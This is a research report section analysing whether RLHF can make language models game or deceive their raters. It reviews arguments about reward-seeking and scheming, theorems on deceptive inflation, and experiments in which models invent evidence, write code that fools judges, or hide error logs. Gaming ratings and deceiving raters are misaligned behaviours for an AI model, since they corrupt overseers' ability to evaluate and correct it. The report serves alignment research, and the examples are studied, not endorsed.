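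### Whether reward creates a pursuit of reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that those computations need not have been about reward. His essay is about policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that developers commonly use for RLHF. Turner disputes the suggestion, found in many descriptions of RLHF, that a model receives reward, likes it and looks for ways to get more.

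Turner's main example is an AI system that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Training strengthens the computations active at the time, which concern rubbish and bins, such as a rule for grabbing rubbish that appears near the centre of view. The system may later learn that the button causes the reward, but he sees no reason why it would try to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a computation aimed at it.

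An opponent could answer that training selects for high reward, so it should eventually produce something that pursues reward. Turner, like Yudkowsky, points to evolution and reproductive success as a counterexample. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reward-seekers, goal-seekers and seekers of red objects equally.

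*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) restates the point. Ringer compares reinforcement learning to breeding dogs, rather than to the more familiar example of training a dog with biscuits. Someone asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though none of them has ever had a biscuit. Ringer applies this to CoinRun, a video game in which researchers always placed a coin at the right-hand end during training. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right. The reward had selected equally for "move to the coin" and "move right", because in training the two rules led to the same place.

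Ringer still sees two risks in RLHF. Raters approve of some outputs that they would reject if they knew more, and training makes those outputs more likely, so the model learns to reward hack out of habit. Training might also produce a model that plans towards some goal of its own, and deceiving raters might serve that goal. Ringer once thought models were certain to play the training game, but came to think they could do so only if training first made them goal-directed.

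Turner overreaches when he writes that a learned goal will obviously not be to get more reward, on the grounds that the model never sees the reward. A language model can learn about reward without receiving the number, because its pretraining text includes descriptions of reinforcement learning and a prompt may spell out how a grader will score the answer. Turner's button example also fits a language model less well than a robot that starts with no knowledge, and he noted in the essay that he had not analysed what pretraining would change. By 2025 he thought it more likely than he had in 2022 that models would pursue reward, partly because pretrained models already have a concept of reward that training could strengthen. He still predicted that standard training would not make them pursue it spontaneously.

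### Why selection can still favour tracking the evaluator

Turner's red-object example assumes that the agent gets reward exactly when it does the task. That assumption fails when the rater has blind spots, and training then favours a policy that satisfies the rater over one that does the task, regardless of how the policy works internally.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, work out what follows from this. They treat a model as a collection of computations that gain or lose influence over its behaviour, depending on whether the behaviour they cause leads training to strengthen them. A coding model, for example, might receive a reward equal to the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. A motivation to pass only the *correct* tests would then earn less than the maximum, since the model could also pass the faulty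 tests and please the reward model. In their simplified picture, three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum:

- Reward-seeking, or the pursuit of something very close to reward.
- Scheming, in which a model has some other long-term goal and seeks high scores so that it will still have influence after training.
- A *kludge* of narrower motivations and habits, each suited to certain cases, which together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

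A scheming model may not care about ratings, but an accurate prediction of them is as useful to it as to a reward-seeker. This largely answers the objection that models do not want reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a paper on RLHF with raters who see only part of what happens, also separates earning approval from wanting it, in mathematical form. It proves that deception is one of two ways such training can fail. The proof concerns which behaviour earns the most approval, so it does not assume that the model wants approval.

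The main difficulty for the threshold argument is that a kludge of separate habits can earn full reward without predicting the evaluator, though it is weak on unfamiliar cases. If training covers 50 equally common kinds of task, each with a different blind spot in the grading, a habit that exploits one blind spot brings extra reward in 2% of episodes. A procedure that predicts what the current grader will overlook can bring extra reward in all of them, so training has many more occasions to strengthen it. It also works on a 51st kind of task, for which the model has no habit yet. Mallen and Shlegeris expect varied training to favour general motivations for roughly this reason. They think a kludge could be enough if there are only a few scoring methods.

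Training may not produce the highest-scoring motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris expect it to stop well short of the maximum, and they expect the result to depend also on what was likely before training began. Pretraining still heavily shapes current models' behaviour, and many models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the hacks that would have earned reward. Habits may be faster, since a model that predicts its grader must do extra work on every task, but a general motivation may be simpler to represent. Nobody has a good way to weigh these considerations against each other, so the framework identifies which outcomes training rewards without giving their probabilities.

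### Consequences for the threshold claim

If prediction and use are separate, models could predict their raters for several generations before this had much effect on their behaviour. The prediction accuracy at which gaming would earn more reward is then only a lower limit on the accuracy at which gaming begins. Training also has to strengthen some computation that uses the prediction to produce an answer. In Turner's account, it can do so only if such a computation is sometimes active when the reward arrives.

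A long delay could make the eventual change more abrupt. A model that had information about hundreds of blind spots but used none of it could begin to exploit many of them soon after training strengthened a single procedure for consulting that information. This is the strongest case for a sudden switch, but the cause would be a change in training rather than a small gain in capability. Two developers could start from the same pretrained model and get different results because only one used varied graders and a long run of reinforcement learning. A kludge, by contrast, would grow one habit at a time, and gaming would increase with it.

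Ordinary training scores would not reveal which of these was happening. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the framework, mainly argues that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. To detect a switch, researchers therefore have to vary what the model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same. The threshold claim would gain support if, within a few model generations, answers on many unrelated tasks began to change to suit whichever grader was described. A growing list of separate exploits that each persisted when the grader changed would be evidence for the spread of habits.

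## Rater error as the size of the incentive

If raters never make mistakes, even a model that predicts them perfectly gets no extra reward for trying to satisfy them instead of doing the task well. The extra reward it can earn depends on how often raters make predictable errors and how much each error raises its rating.

### A limit on the gain

Treat a rating as an answer's true quality plus an error, measured on the same scale. Suppose a task-doing policy gives the best possible answer, A. A rater-satisfying policy gives a different answer, B, because it predicts a higher rating for B. The extra rating it earns is

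(error of B − error of A) − (quality of A − quality of B)

The second bracket cannot be negative, because A is the best answer. The gain is therefore at most the difference between the two errors, and switching to B never pays if raters judge both answers correctly. Errors that the policy cannot predict add nothing on average, since it can't tell which prompts they will affect. Over all prompts, this gives

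largest average gain = share of prompts with a predictable error × average rating gained on each

Suppose raters approve or reject answers to 1,000 prompts. On 80 of them, they reject the right answer and approve a particular wrong one. A model can predict 50 of these mistakes but can't tell the other 30 prompts from those the raters judge correctly. A policy that always gives the right answer receives 920 approvals. A policy that gives the approved wrong answer on the 50 predictable prompts and the right answer on the rest receives 970. It gains 0.05 approvals per prompt and gets 50 fewer answers right.

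Suppose the developers halve the errors, so that raters are wrong on 40 prompts and the model can predict 25 of those mistakes. The approvals become 960 and 985. The gain halves to 0.025, but the rater-satisfying policy still earns more. Reducing the total number of errors might not shrink the gain at all. For example, a majority vote of several raters might remove the 30 unpredictable errors and leave the 50 predictable ones, which would keep the lead at 50 approvals.

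A more capable model might learn to predict all 80 errors, but its gain could never exceed 0.08, because the limit depends only on how often the raters err. This limit holds only if the 80 include mistakes about any answer the policy could give. Developers who count errors only on ordinary answers will underestimate the limit if the policy can produce unusual answers that fool raters more often.

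The sign of the gain matters because the fourth step of the threshold argument is a claim about which policy earns more. An ideal optimiser would choose the higher-rated policy however small its lead, so better raters could reverse the result only by leaving no predictable error worth exploiting. (Penalties for failed attempts could also reverse it.)

Real training has to find the better policy from a limited number of noisy ratings. To distinguish approval rates of 92% and 97% by two standard errors, a statistician would need about 160 graded answers from each policy. If the model could predict only 5 of the 80 mistakes, the rates would be 92% and 92.5%, and the statistician would need about 23,000 from each. InstructGPT's whole reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts. Training updates contain the same kind of noise, although training doesn't explicitly run this comparison. A KL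 penalty or the extra work of predicting the rater could also outweigh such a small advantage. Training might therefore never produce a general strategy of satisfying raters, even if that strategy would get slightly more approval. A narrow habit is easier to learn if the 5 prompts have something recognisable in common, because on each of them the rater approves the wrong answer and rejects the right one.

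### Whether networks learn from wrong labels

All this assumes that training teaches models the raters' mistakes. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir, Simplicia questions this assumption. She finds the argument from systematic error plausible as philosophy but cannot reconcile it with experiments in which neural networks learned well from mostly wrong labels. She asks why biased ratings would cause more than a small loss of performance.

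In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Their best network still identified 91% of the test digits. This is possible because the correct digit receives the most labels. A hundred random labels spread over ten digits put about 10 on each, and the one correct label brings the correct digit to about 11.

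They also tried biased errors, keeping 20 wrong labels for every correct one but making particular wrong digits increasingly common. The networks did about as well as with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong digit appeared almost as often as the right one.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued, in an online discussion of the dialogue, that this result fits item 20 of Yudkowsky's list. If labellers label 20% of 1s as 7s, a network trained on their labels gives 7 a probability of about 20% when shown a 1. It still outputs 1, because it outputs only the most likely label. Accuracy therefore hardly changes as the errors increase, until the two labels are equally common. Wentworth read the graph as showing a fall from nearly 90% to about 50% at that point, and he would expect accuracy close to zero once the wrong label was the most common. He interprets item 20 as being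 about cases where raters usually choose the wrong answer, and in those cases the network learns the wrong answer.

The other side replied that "mislabelled often, but less than half the time" is a compact description of an error. If so, Item 20 implies that harm should have grown well before the tie, but it did not appear. Another objection was that a graph for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, shows accuracy falling as random labels accumulate, although the correct label remains the most common throughout. If only the most likely label mattered, the curve should be flat.

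Rolnick and colleagues suggest an explanation for the falling curve. They kept the number of correct labels fixed, but noisier data required more correct labels for the same result. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Random labels mostly cancel out, but not completely in a limited dataset. The decline is therefore compatible with Wentworth's account.

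Wentworth has the stronger argument here, though he did not think the experiment very relevant either way. In the experiment, a wrong label could depend on which digit an image showed but not on the particular image. Nothing searched for images that labellers misjudge, whereas a policy in RLHF effectively searches for outputs that raters misjudge. The collapse at the tie is a real threshold in how often the labellers err, but it is not evidence for a threshold in the model's capability.

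If three raters in ten prefer a wrong answer, the right answer still wins seven comparisons in ten, so a model that can find it has no incentive to give the wrong one. But if the model can't find the right answer, admitting failure might earn no approvals, while a convincing wrong answer earns three in ten. Mistakes by a minority of raters are therefore enough to reward deception on tasks too hard for the model.

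### Copying a weak supervisor

The same discussion turned to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small model to stand in for human raters and a large model to stand in for a future system that knows more than its raters do. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large "student" model on those labels, mistakes included. On their scale, 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, the small model, and 1 means it did as well as a large model trained on correct labels.

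GPT-4 typically scored about 0.5 on language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. Students usually scored only about 0.1 on predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred, the task closest to RLHF.

Wentworth roughly estimated how much accuracy the students lost by copying their supervisor's errors. For the language tasks, he assumed the supervisor was right 60% of the time. The student matched it in about 90% of those cases, so the student's own mistakes made up 6% of all cases. When the supervisor was wrong, the student matched it in perhaps 70% of cases, or 28% of the total. On these figures, the student is wrong 34% of the time, and 28 of those 34 percentage points come from copying.

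Another commenter objected that this calculation assumes the student would have correctly answered every question the supervisor got wrong if it hadn't copied the supervisor. Some questions are hard for both models, and two models trained separately on correct labels would also share many mistakes. When the student and supervisor are about the same size, they share most errors, yet training the student on correct labels would hardly have improved it.

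The paper also reports that models trained on correct labels averaged 82% on a subset of the language tasks, so they were wrong 18% of the time without a weak supervisor to copy. If that error rate applied to Wentworth's case, weak supervision would account for about 16 of the 34 points, or roughly half the student's errors. The comparison is weak evidence because it mixes different tasks, but it suggests that copying was a large cause of error, but not the dominant one.

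Burns and colleagues found more direct evidence of copying, because students agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student kept fitting the labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the score by about 0.15 compared with the end of training.

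Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, the opposite of what a simple version of the threshold argument predicts. This is presumably in part because larger models share fewer weaknesses with a small supervisor. Burns and colleagues also warn that the result may be too optimistic about human supervisors. Human mistakes might be much easier for the students to predict, because pretraining taught them to imitate an enormous amount of human writing but not the behavior of small language models.

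In an appendix, they tested this worry by making the supervisor's errors easier or harder to predict. When the student could reproduce the supervisor's judgements exactly, it did hardly better than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student did much better than the labels it was trained on. When they added random errors to a predictable supervisor's labels, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the predictable ones, so it performed roughly as well as the original supervisor.

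The most extreme version stated the supervisor's verdict in every prompt, then asked what the model thought. Copying the verdict then required no skill, and the average score fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Adding a training term that rewards the model's confidence in its own predictions had raised the score to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but here the score with that term was only 0.046.

Predictability can therefore matter a great deal even when the number of errors stays the same, as the formula for the gain implies. The appendix is better evidence for the threshold argument than the main results, although real raters do not announce their verdicts in advance. It also tests little between easy copying and the ordinary case, so it does not show whether the damage would grow gradually or suddenly as human errors became easier to predict.

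A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives a related result. Under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. A student that copies its supervisor exactly never disagrees with it, so the result guarantees no improvement. The paper recommends using accurate, well-calibrated supervisors and warns against training the student on their labels for too long.

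### Raters who see only part of what happens

Unlike the experiments on labels, RLHF involves a search for answers that raters will misjudge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves what this search leads to when raters see only part of the policy's behaviour. In its main example, an AI agent installs software and can add a command that hides error messages from the log the rater reads. In one illustration, a visible failure gives the session a total value of −4, but if the agent hides the failure, the rater believes the total is +1.

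The proof is short. Let J be the average true value of a policy's behaviour, and let J_obs be the average value that raters believe they are seeing. E⁺ is the average amount by which they overestimate the value, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Compare the truly best policy with a policy that is best according to ratings but not in truth. The second has a lower J. Provided the truly best policy does not also top the ratings, the second has a higher J_obs. So E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher for the second policy, which means that it makes raters overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. The paper names the two possibilities:

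- *Deceptive inflation* means increasing the raters' overestimates and so appearing better, as when the agent hides errors.
- *Overjustification* means reducing their underestimates at a cost to the real task, as when the agent fills the log with details that the rater doesn't want, to prove that the installation worked.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gives childhood examples of deceptive inflation and overjustification in Daniel Filan's interview *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house but would rather play can sweep dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. He can also overjustify by walking through the living room with a broom so that his parents see him working, although the detour wastes time and interrupts their television.

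The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, that raters choose between behaviours by the usual probability formula, and that developers collect unlimited comparisons. It assumes nothing about the policy's ability to model people. Emmons explains that the definition covers an agent that learns by trial and error which behaviour creates false beliefs. Like the failure of the 2017 robot hand, this failure does not depend on premise 2 of the threshold argument.

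The installation example does contain a sudden switch. A rater who sees no error message might suspect that the agent hid one. Hiding errors earns the best ratings until that suspicion reaches a certain level, after which logging normally earns better ones. In simulations, the agent switched at exactly the level the theory predicted. If raters are too suspicious, though, an agent may overjustify its work to reassure them. As with the tied labels, the evaluators determine where the switch happens.

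The theorem does not show how much harm these failures cause. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on the loss from a different kind of mistake, in which raters misjudge the abilities of the system they are training. For example, a rater who believes that a self-driving car is an expert might prefer a short road along a cliff, which would be disastrous if the trained car drove badly. If the rater misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, then under simplifying assumptions the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The limit is 10δ if γ is 0.9 and 100δ if γ is 0.99, so a small rating error can lead to a large loss in long tasks. In a separate study with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues found that simple prompts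 about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour people preferred.

### More convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a language model better at misleading people, using two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

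The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, small even at the time. For the reading task, they used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

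Human judges evaluated answers to 250 questions per task, written by the models from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. The judges earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model had written an answer.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
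|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. The last column covers only questions the models got wrong both before and after training, so it does not just reflect a different mix of questions. After training with the task-specific reward model, people were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than guessing.

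The reading models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming models wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the judges' own tests but failed others. As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. The imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore probably caused the misleading outputs.

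The programming study also measured how predictable the judges were. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether a program was correct and 0.59 with whether it passed the two easy tests. The correlation between two human judges was only slightly higher, at 0.63. A very crude model of the raters, based only on the easy tests, therefore predicted their ratings better than correctness did, and nearly as well as another rater did.

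These tasks were hard for the models and the judges had little time, so the incentive to mislead was unusually large. When a model can readily improve at the task itself, training can raise its ratings in a less harmful way. But an error rate measured before training can be misleading, because training in this experiment moved the models towards answers that people judge badly, which raised the error rate. The researchers used one size of model for each task, so their results do not show how the effect changes with capability, but they do show that it can begin in small models that are far from having the sophisticated understanding of raters that Cotra describes.

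### Agreement among raters and choice blindness

Developers seldom know the right answers for tasks that rely on human ratings, so they often measure how much raters agree instead. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences. They agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The dataset's own figure for agreement between researchers and raters was 63%.

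If every pair had a better answer and raters erred independently, 63% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 75% of the time. But that figure is a poor measure of the incentive to game the ratings, because a policy cannot exploit independent errors. If all raters shared the same blind spot, they would agree perfectly, and a policy could exploit every one of their errors. Low agreement may also reflect real differences of taste. Wu cites research in which raters' preferences diverged on over 30% of examples for systematic reasons. Such differences might let a model tailor its answers if it could recognise who was rating them.

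Wu's main experiment tested whether raters notice when someone swaps their choices. Participants picked the better of two answers and then explained their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap *choice blindness*. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, but praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

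The result mainly suggests that asking raters to justify their choices is a poor way to check those choices. It doesn't show that 91% of ratings are mistaken, because participants chose before the swap, and a choice could be sound even if the person later defended its opposite.

Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 33% halved it for one with 2 billion. The usual accuracy measure barely reflected the damage, falling by less than one percentage point when 10% of labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left most of it intact. This is worrying because raters presumably err most on close calls.

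With half the labels reversed, the data contained no information about which answers people preferred. The resulting reward model still tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.39 between score and length, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the original labels. Random mistakes by raters can therefore become a predictable bias in the reward model, which a policy can exploit even though it could not have exploited the mistakes directly.

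## What would make the switch sudden

Rater error determines how much a policy can gain by gaming its ratings, but not how suddenly policies start to benefit. The simplest mechanism that could make the change sudden is the penalty for getting caught.

### Punishment for failed deception

Steinhardt worked through an example in 2023. Raters score answers from 1 to 7. A typical good answer gets 6, a deception that the rater misses gets 6.5, and a deception that the rater catches gets 1. If a deception succeeds with probability p, its average rating is 1 + 5.5p, which is higher than 6 only when

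p > (6 − 1) / (6.5 − 1) ≈ 91%

If the chance that a model's deception would succeed rises from 90% to 92%, the model's best policy changes from never trying to deceive its evaluators to trying on every prompt.

Steinhardt had in mind what he called stark deception, which nobody who noticed it could mistake for an honest error or general agreeableness. A very stark example would be setting up fake accounts on a web forum to support a false answer. He suggested that models might not deceive overtly at all until they were already very good at it.

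The 91% threshold, above which deception gets a higher average rating than honesty, depends on the ratings he chose. If raters gave a detected deception 4 instead of 1, the threshold would be 80%. If instead the task were so hard that the model's best honest answer got only 3, the threshold would be 36%.

Steinhardt also pointed out that the chance of success varies between inputs, so a model would deceive only on those where its chance exceeds 91%. Suppose the success rates are spread evenly from 10 points below the average to 10 points above it. With an average of 80%, the highest rate is 90%, so the model would never deceive. With an average of 85%, it would deceive on about 20% of inputs, and with an average of 90%, on about 45%.

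In this version, deception starts when the average success rate passes 81%, then spreads to another 5% of inputs with each further percentage point. If the success rates on all inputs lay within one point of the average, the whole change would take two points. How sudden the change is therefore depends on how similar the success rates are across inputs. Steinhardt expected deception to grow nonlinearly with model size and data. The flat stretch below 81% fits that expectation, but nonlinear growth is a much weaker prediction than a sudden switch.

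### How the KL penalty blurs the jump

These calculations assume that nothing restrains the policy from taking the highest-rated option. Under that assumption, the jump follows mathematically. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that if a policy always picks a single best action and two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make the policy switch from one to the other.

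The KL penalty changes this. Let q be the share of answers in which the trained policy deceives, q₀ the share in which the starting model does, and Δ the average reward that deceiving adds. The policy maximises

q · Δ − β · [q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

At the maximum, a tiny change in q makes no difference to the total, so the slope is zero:

Δ = β · [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(q₀/(1 − q₀))]

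Rearranging gives the odds of deception after training:

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) · e^(Δ/β)

This is the two-option case of the general rule that the best policy weights each output by its starting probability times e^(reward/β). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the rule by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times a policy's divergence from this weighted one. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so there is only one best policy.

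In Steinhardt's example Δ is 5.5p − 5. If the starting model deceives in 1% of answers, the best policy deceives this often:

| Chance that a deception succeeds | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 92% | 1.1% | 2% | 80% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 9% | nearly 100% |
| 100% | 1.6% | 60% | nearly 100% |

With β at 0.1, deception only becomes more common than it was in the starting model once its chance of success passes 91%, and it remains a minority behavior until success is almost certain. With β at 0.01, the change is almost as sudden as the switch Steinhardt describes. In general, going from 10% deception to 90% takes a rise of about 0.8β in the chance of success, which is 8 percentage points for β = 0.1 and less than one point for β = 0.01.

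The starting rate of deception determines where the change happens, and β determines how steep it is. If the starting model deceived once in 10,000 answers, then at β = 0.1 the rate would rise to only about 1.5%, even if deception always succeeded. At β = 0.01 the lower starting rate would hardly matter, moving the point at which half the answers are deceptive from a success rate of 91.7% to 92.6%. When the penalty is weak, answers with almost any advantage eventually predominate, a point that *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes about small β in general.

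Strictly speaking, a policy trained to the optimum under a KL penalty never jumps. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that every output the starting model could produce keeps some probability. Xu also limited how sharply the policy can change as rewards change, for training that includes an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour. The KL penalty amounts to such a bonus plus a fixed term for each output, so the same limit applies. For a single decision, changing every reward by at most 0.01 can shift at most 5% of the policy's probability when β is 0.1, and at most 50% when β is 0.01. For long tasks, the limit is looser by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on later rewards. That factor is 100 when γ is 0.99.

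Harsher punishment delays the switch but makes it more sudden. Suppose the developers score a detected deception at −20 instead of 1. Deception then raises the expected score only if it succeeds more than 98% of the time. But each percentage point of success changes the expected score almost five times as much, because the gap between the scores for success and detection is wider. With β at 0.1 and a 1% starting rate, the best policy deceives in 0.7% of answers at 98% success, about 10% at 99% and 60% at 100%. With the milder punishment, the same rise took roughly 10 percentage points.

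The comparisons above are between finished policies, but behaviour can also change quickly within a single training run, even when the reward advantage stays constant. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows that under idealised learning, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly. Suppose deception begins at one answer in 10,000 and its odds double every 100 steps. It stays below 10% for the first 1,000 steps, then rises from 10% to 90% in about 630 steps. Such a curve shows how fast training changes behaviour, so it is not by itself evidence for the threshold claim, which is about the effect of capability.

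### One strategy in place of many habits

So far, this report has treated deception as a single option with a single chance of success. A general change of policy needs something that links many kinds of task. Steinhardt proposed that new behaviour often appears when a complex heuristic, or rule of thumb, begins to outperform a simpler one. His main example is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Small models do worse this way than when they answer directly, because they make mistakes in the steps that lead to wrong answers, but once models are very large, they do better.

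People made that switch by learning to prompt large models differently. Steinhardt argued that training can cause similar switches inside a model, which may start relying on a different internal feature once that feature predicts better. For a model trained on human ratings, the simple heuristic would be to do the task, with a few habits such as flattery, and the complex one would be to work out what the particular evaluator will believe and answer accordingly.

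He gave several reasons to expect the complex heuristic to gain ground. Pretraining text describes politeness, truthfulness and flattery at length but contains less of what a model would need to know to deceive someone outright, such as which sources a particular reader would check. More rating data would fill that gap. Longer conversations would let a model adapt to an individual, whereas in a short exchange it can only use what works on an average person. A model with internet access could also alter the evidence that a rater sees. These trends are gradual, so they explain why one heuristic would eventually overtake another, but the switch would be sudden only because of the overtaking itself.

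When the general strategy overtakes the model's existing habits, the jump is as large as the share of inputs the model could already have exploited but had not. Steinhardt's numbers give a rough sense of its size. Suppose again that success rates are spread 10 points either side of the average, and that the model's existing habits exploit 3% of inputs. If training strengthens the general strategy when the average success rate is 82%, deception is advantageous on about 5% of inputs, so the rate rises from 3% to 5% and nobody notices. If training strengthens it only when the average has reached 90%, the rate rises to 45%.

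A large jump therefore requires a long delay between predicting raters and acting on the predictions. Even after an abrupt change in how it chooses answers, a policy that predicts its evaluator well will answer honestly on the many inputs where it predicts that deception would be caught, so the number of deceptive answers would continue to grow with skill.

### Two learning curves

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described a different route in the online discussion of weak-to-strong generalisation. He considered a fixed weak supervisor and a series of ever stronger students. He expected that, on most tasks, developers could keep true performance from falling as the students got stronger, provided that no student deliberately performed badly and that developers gave feedback on the steps of the work and stopped training at the right moment. He expected performance to level off because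 they would have to stop early.

But he didn't think this was certain. As models grow, they get better at both the task and predicting the supervisor's errors, and each kind of learning probably follows an S-shaped curve. He pointed out that true performance can fall with scale if the two curves have different midpoints and slopes.

A made-up case shows what a sudden switch requires. Suppose a model with capability s can do a share 1/(1 + e^(−s)) of tasks. Raters make predictable errors on 20% of prompts, and when the model can predict the error, it gives the wrong answer they prefer. The model can predict a share 1/(1 + e^(−k(s − m))) of these errors, where m is the midpoint of the curve and k is its steepness. The last three columns give true performance.

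| Capability s | Tasks the model can do | Errors learned alongside the task (m = 0, k = 1) | Errors learned later (m = 3, k = 1) | Errors learned later and faster (m = 3, k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 83% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 86% | 86% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 84% | 79% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

When the model learns the raters' errors alongside the task, performance rises throughout but ends lower than it should. When it learns them later, performance peaks and then declines. When it learns them later and faster, performance drops by about nine points between s = 2 and s = 4, just after developers have watched it rise for a long time. All three cases reach the same final performance, since the final loss depends only on how often the raters err.

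Greenblatt's argument establishes that a decline is possible without any plan to deceive and without any penalty for getting caught. It gives less support for a sudden decline, because the steep fall comes from the steep error curve, and why models would learn to predict errors so abruptly still needs explaining. If anything, the weak-to-strong experiments are evidence against this, since larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. Greenblatt proposed a more direct test, in which researchers would pretrain models of different sizes on video games with exploitable flaws and then fine-tune them on a new game that also has one. He thought smarter models would likely end up playing the intended game worse when exploiting the flaw was ultimately the better strategy, even with early stopping.

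### What spreads the change out

Varied tasks make the transition more gradual, as the spread in success rates showed. A mix of raters can delay it, but may make it more sudden when it comes. Suppose one rater in ten is thorough enough to catch every deception, and the model cannot predict who will read its answer. Its chance of success can never exceed 90%, so on Steinhardt's ratings stark deception is never worthwhile, however well the model predicts the other nine. But if longer conversations let the model identify the thorough rater, its success rate with everyone else might already be close to 100%, and deception would become worthwhile for 90% of answers at once.

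Partial knowledge more reliably makes the switch gradual. For example, a model might attempt deception only when it estimates its chance of success at above 91%. If its true chance is 88% but its estimates for individual answers range from 83% to 93%, it would attempt deception in about 21% of answers. Raters would catch 12% of those attempts, or about 25 in every 1,000 answers. For the first deception to succeed without any earlier warning, as in dsj's scenario, the model has to judge its own chances unusually well.

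Much gaming also involves no gamble. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an agent that divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluator measures. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, rather than the true objective, drives the agent's behaviour. They prove that the agent neglects the unmeasured aspects whenever λ is above zero. The neglect grows gradually as λ rises, because each extra unit of effort on any aspect brings less than the one before. Suppose there is one measured aspect and one unmeasured, equally valuable, and returns grow as the square root of effort. The unmeasured aspect then gets 50% of the effort when λ is 0, 45% at 0.1, 20% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.9. A student can follow the same pattern, spending less and less time on whatever the exam leaves out without ever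 deciding to neglect it.

Wang and Huang conjecture that agents past some threshold of capability go beyond gaming the evaluation and start to damage the evaluation system itself. They support this with a partial formal analysis but do not prove it. The conjecture is closer to Cotra's worry about a model that seizes control of its rewards than to the claim that ordinary ratings fail suddenly.

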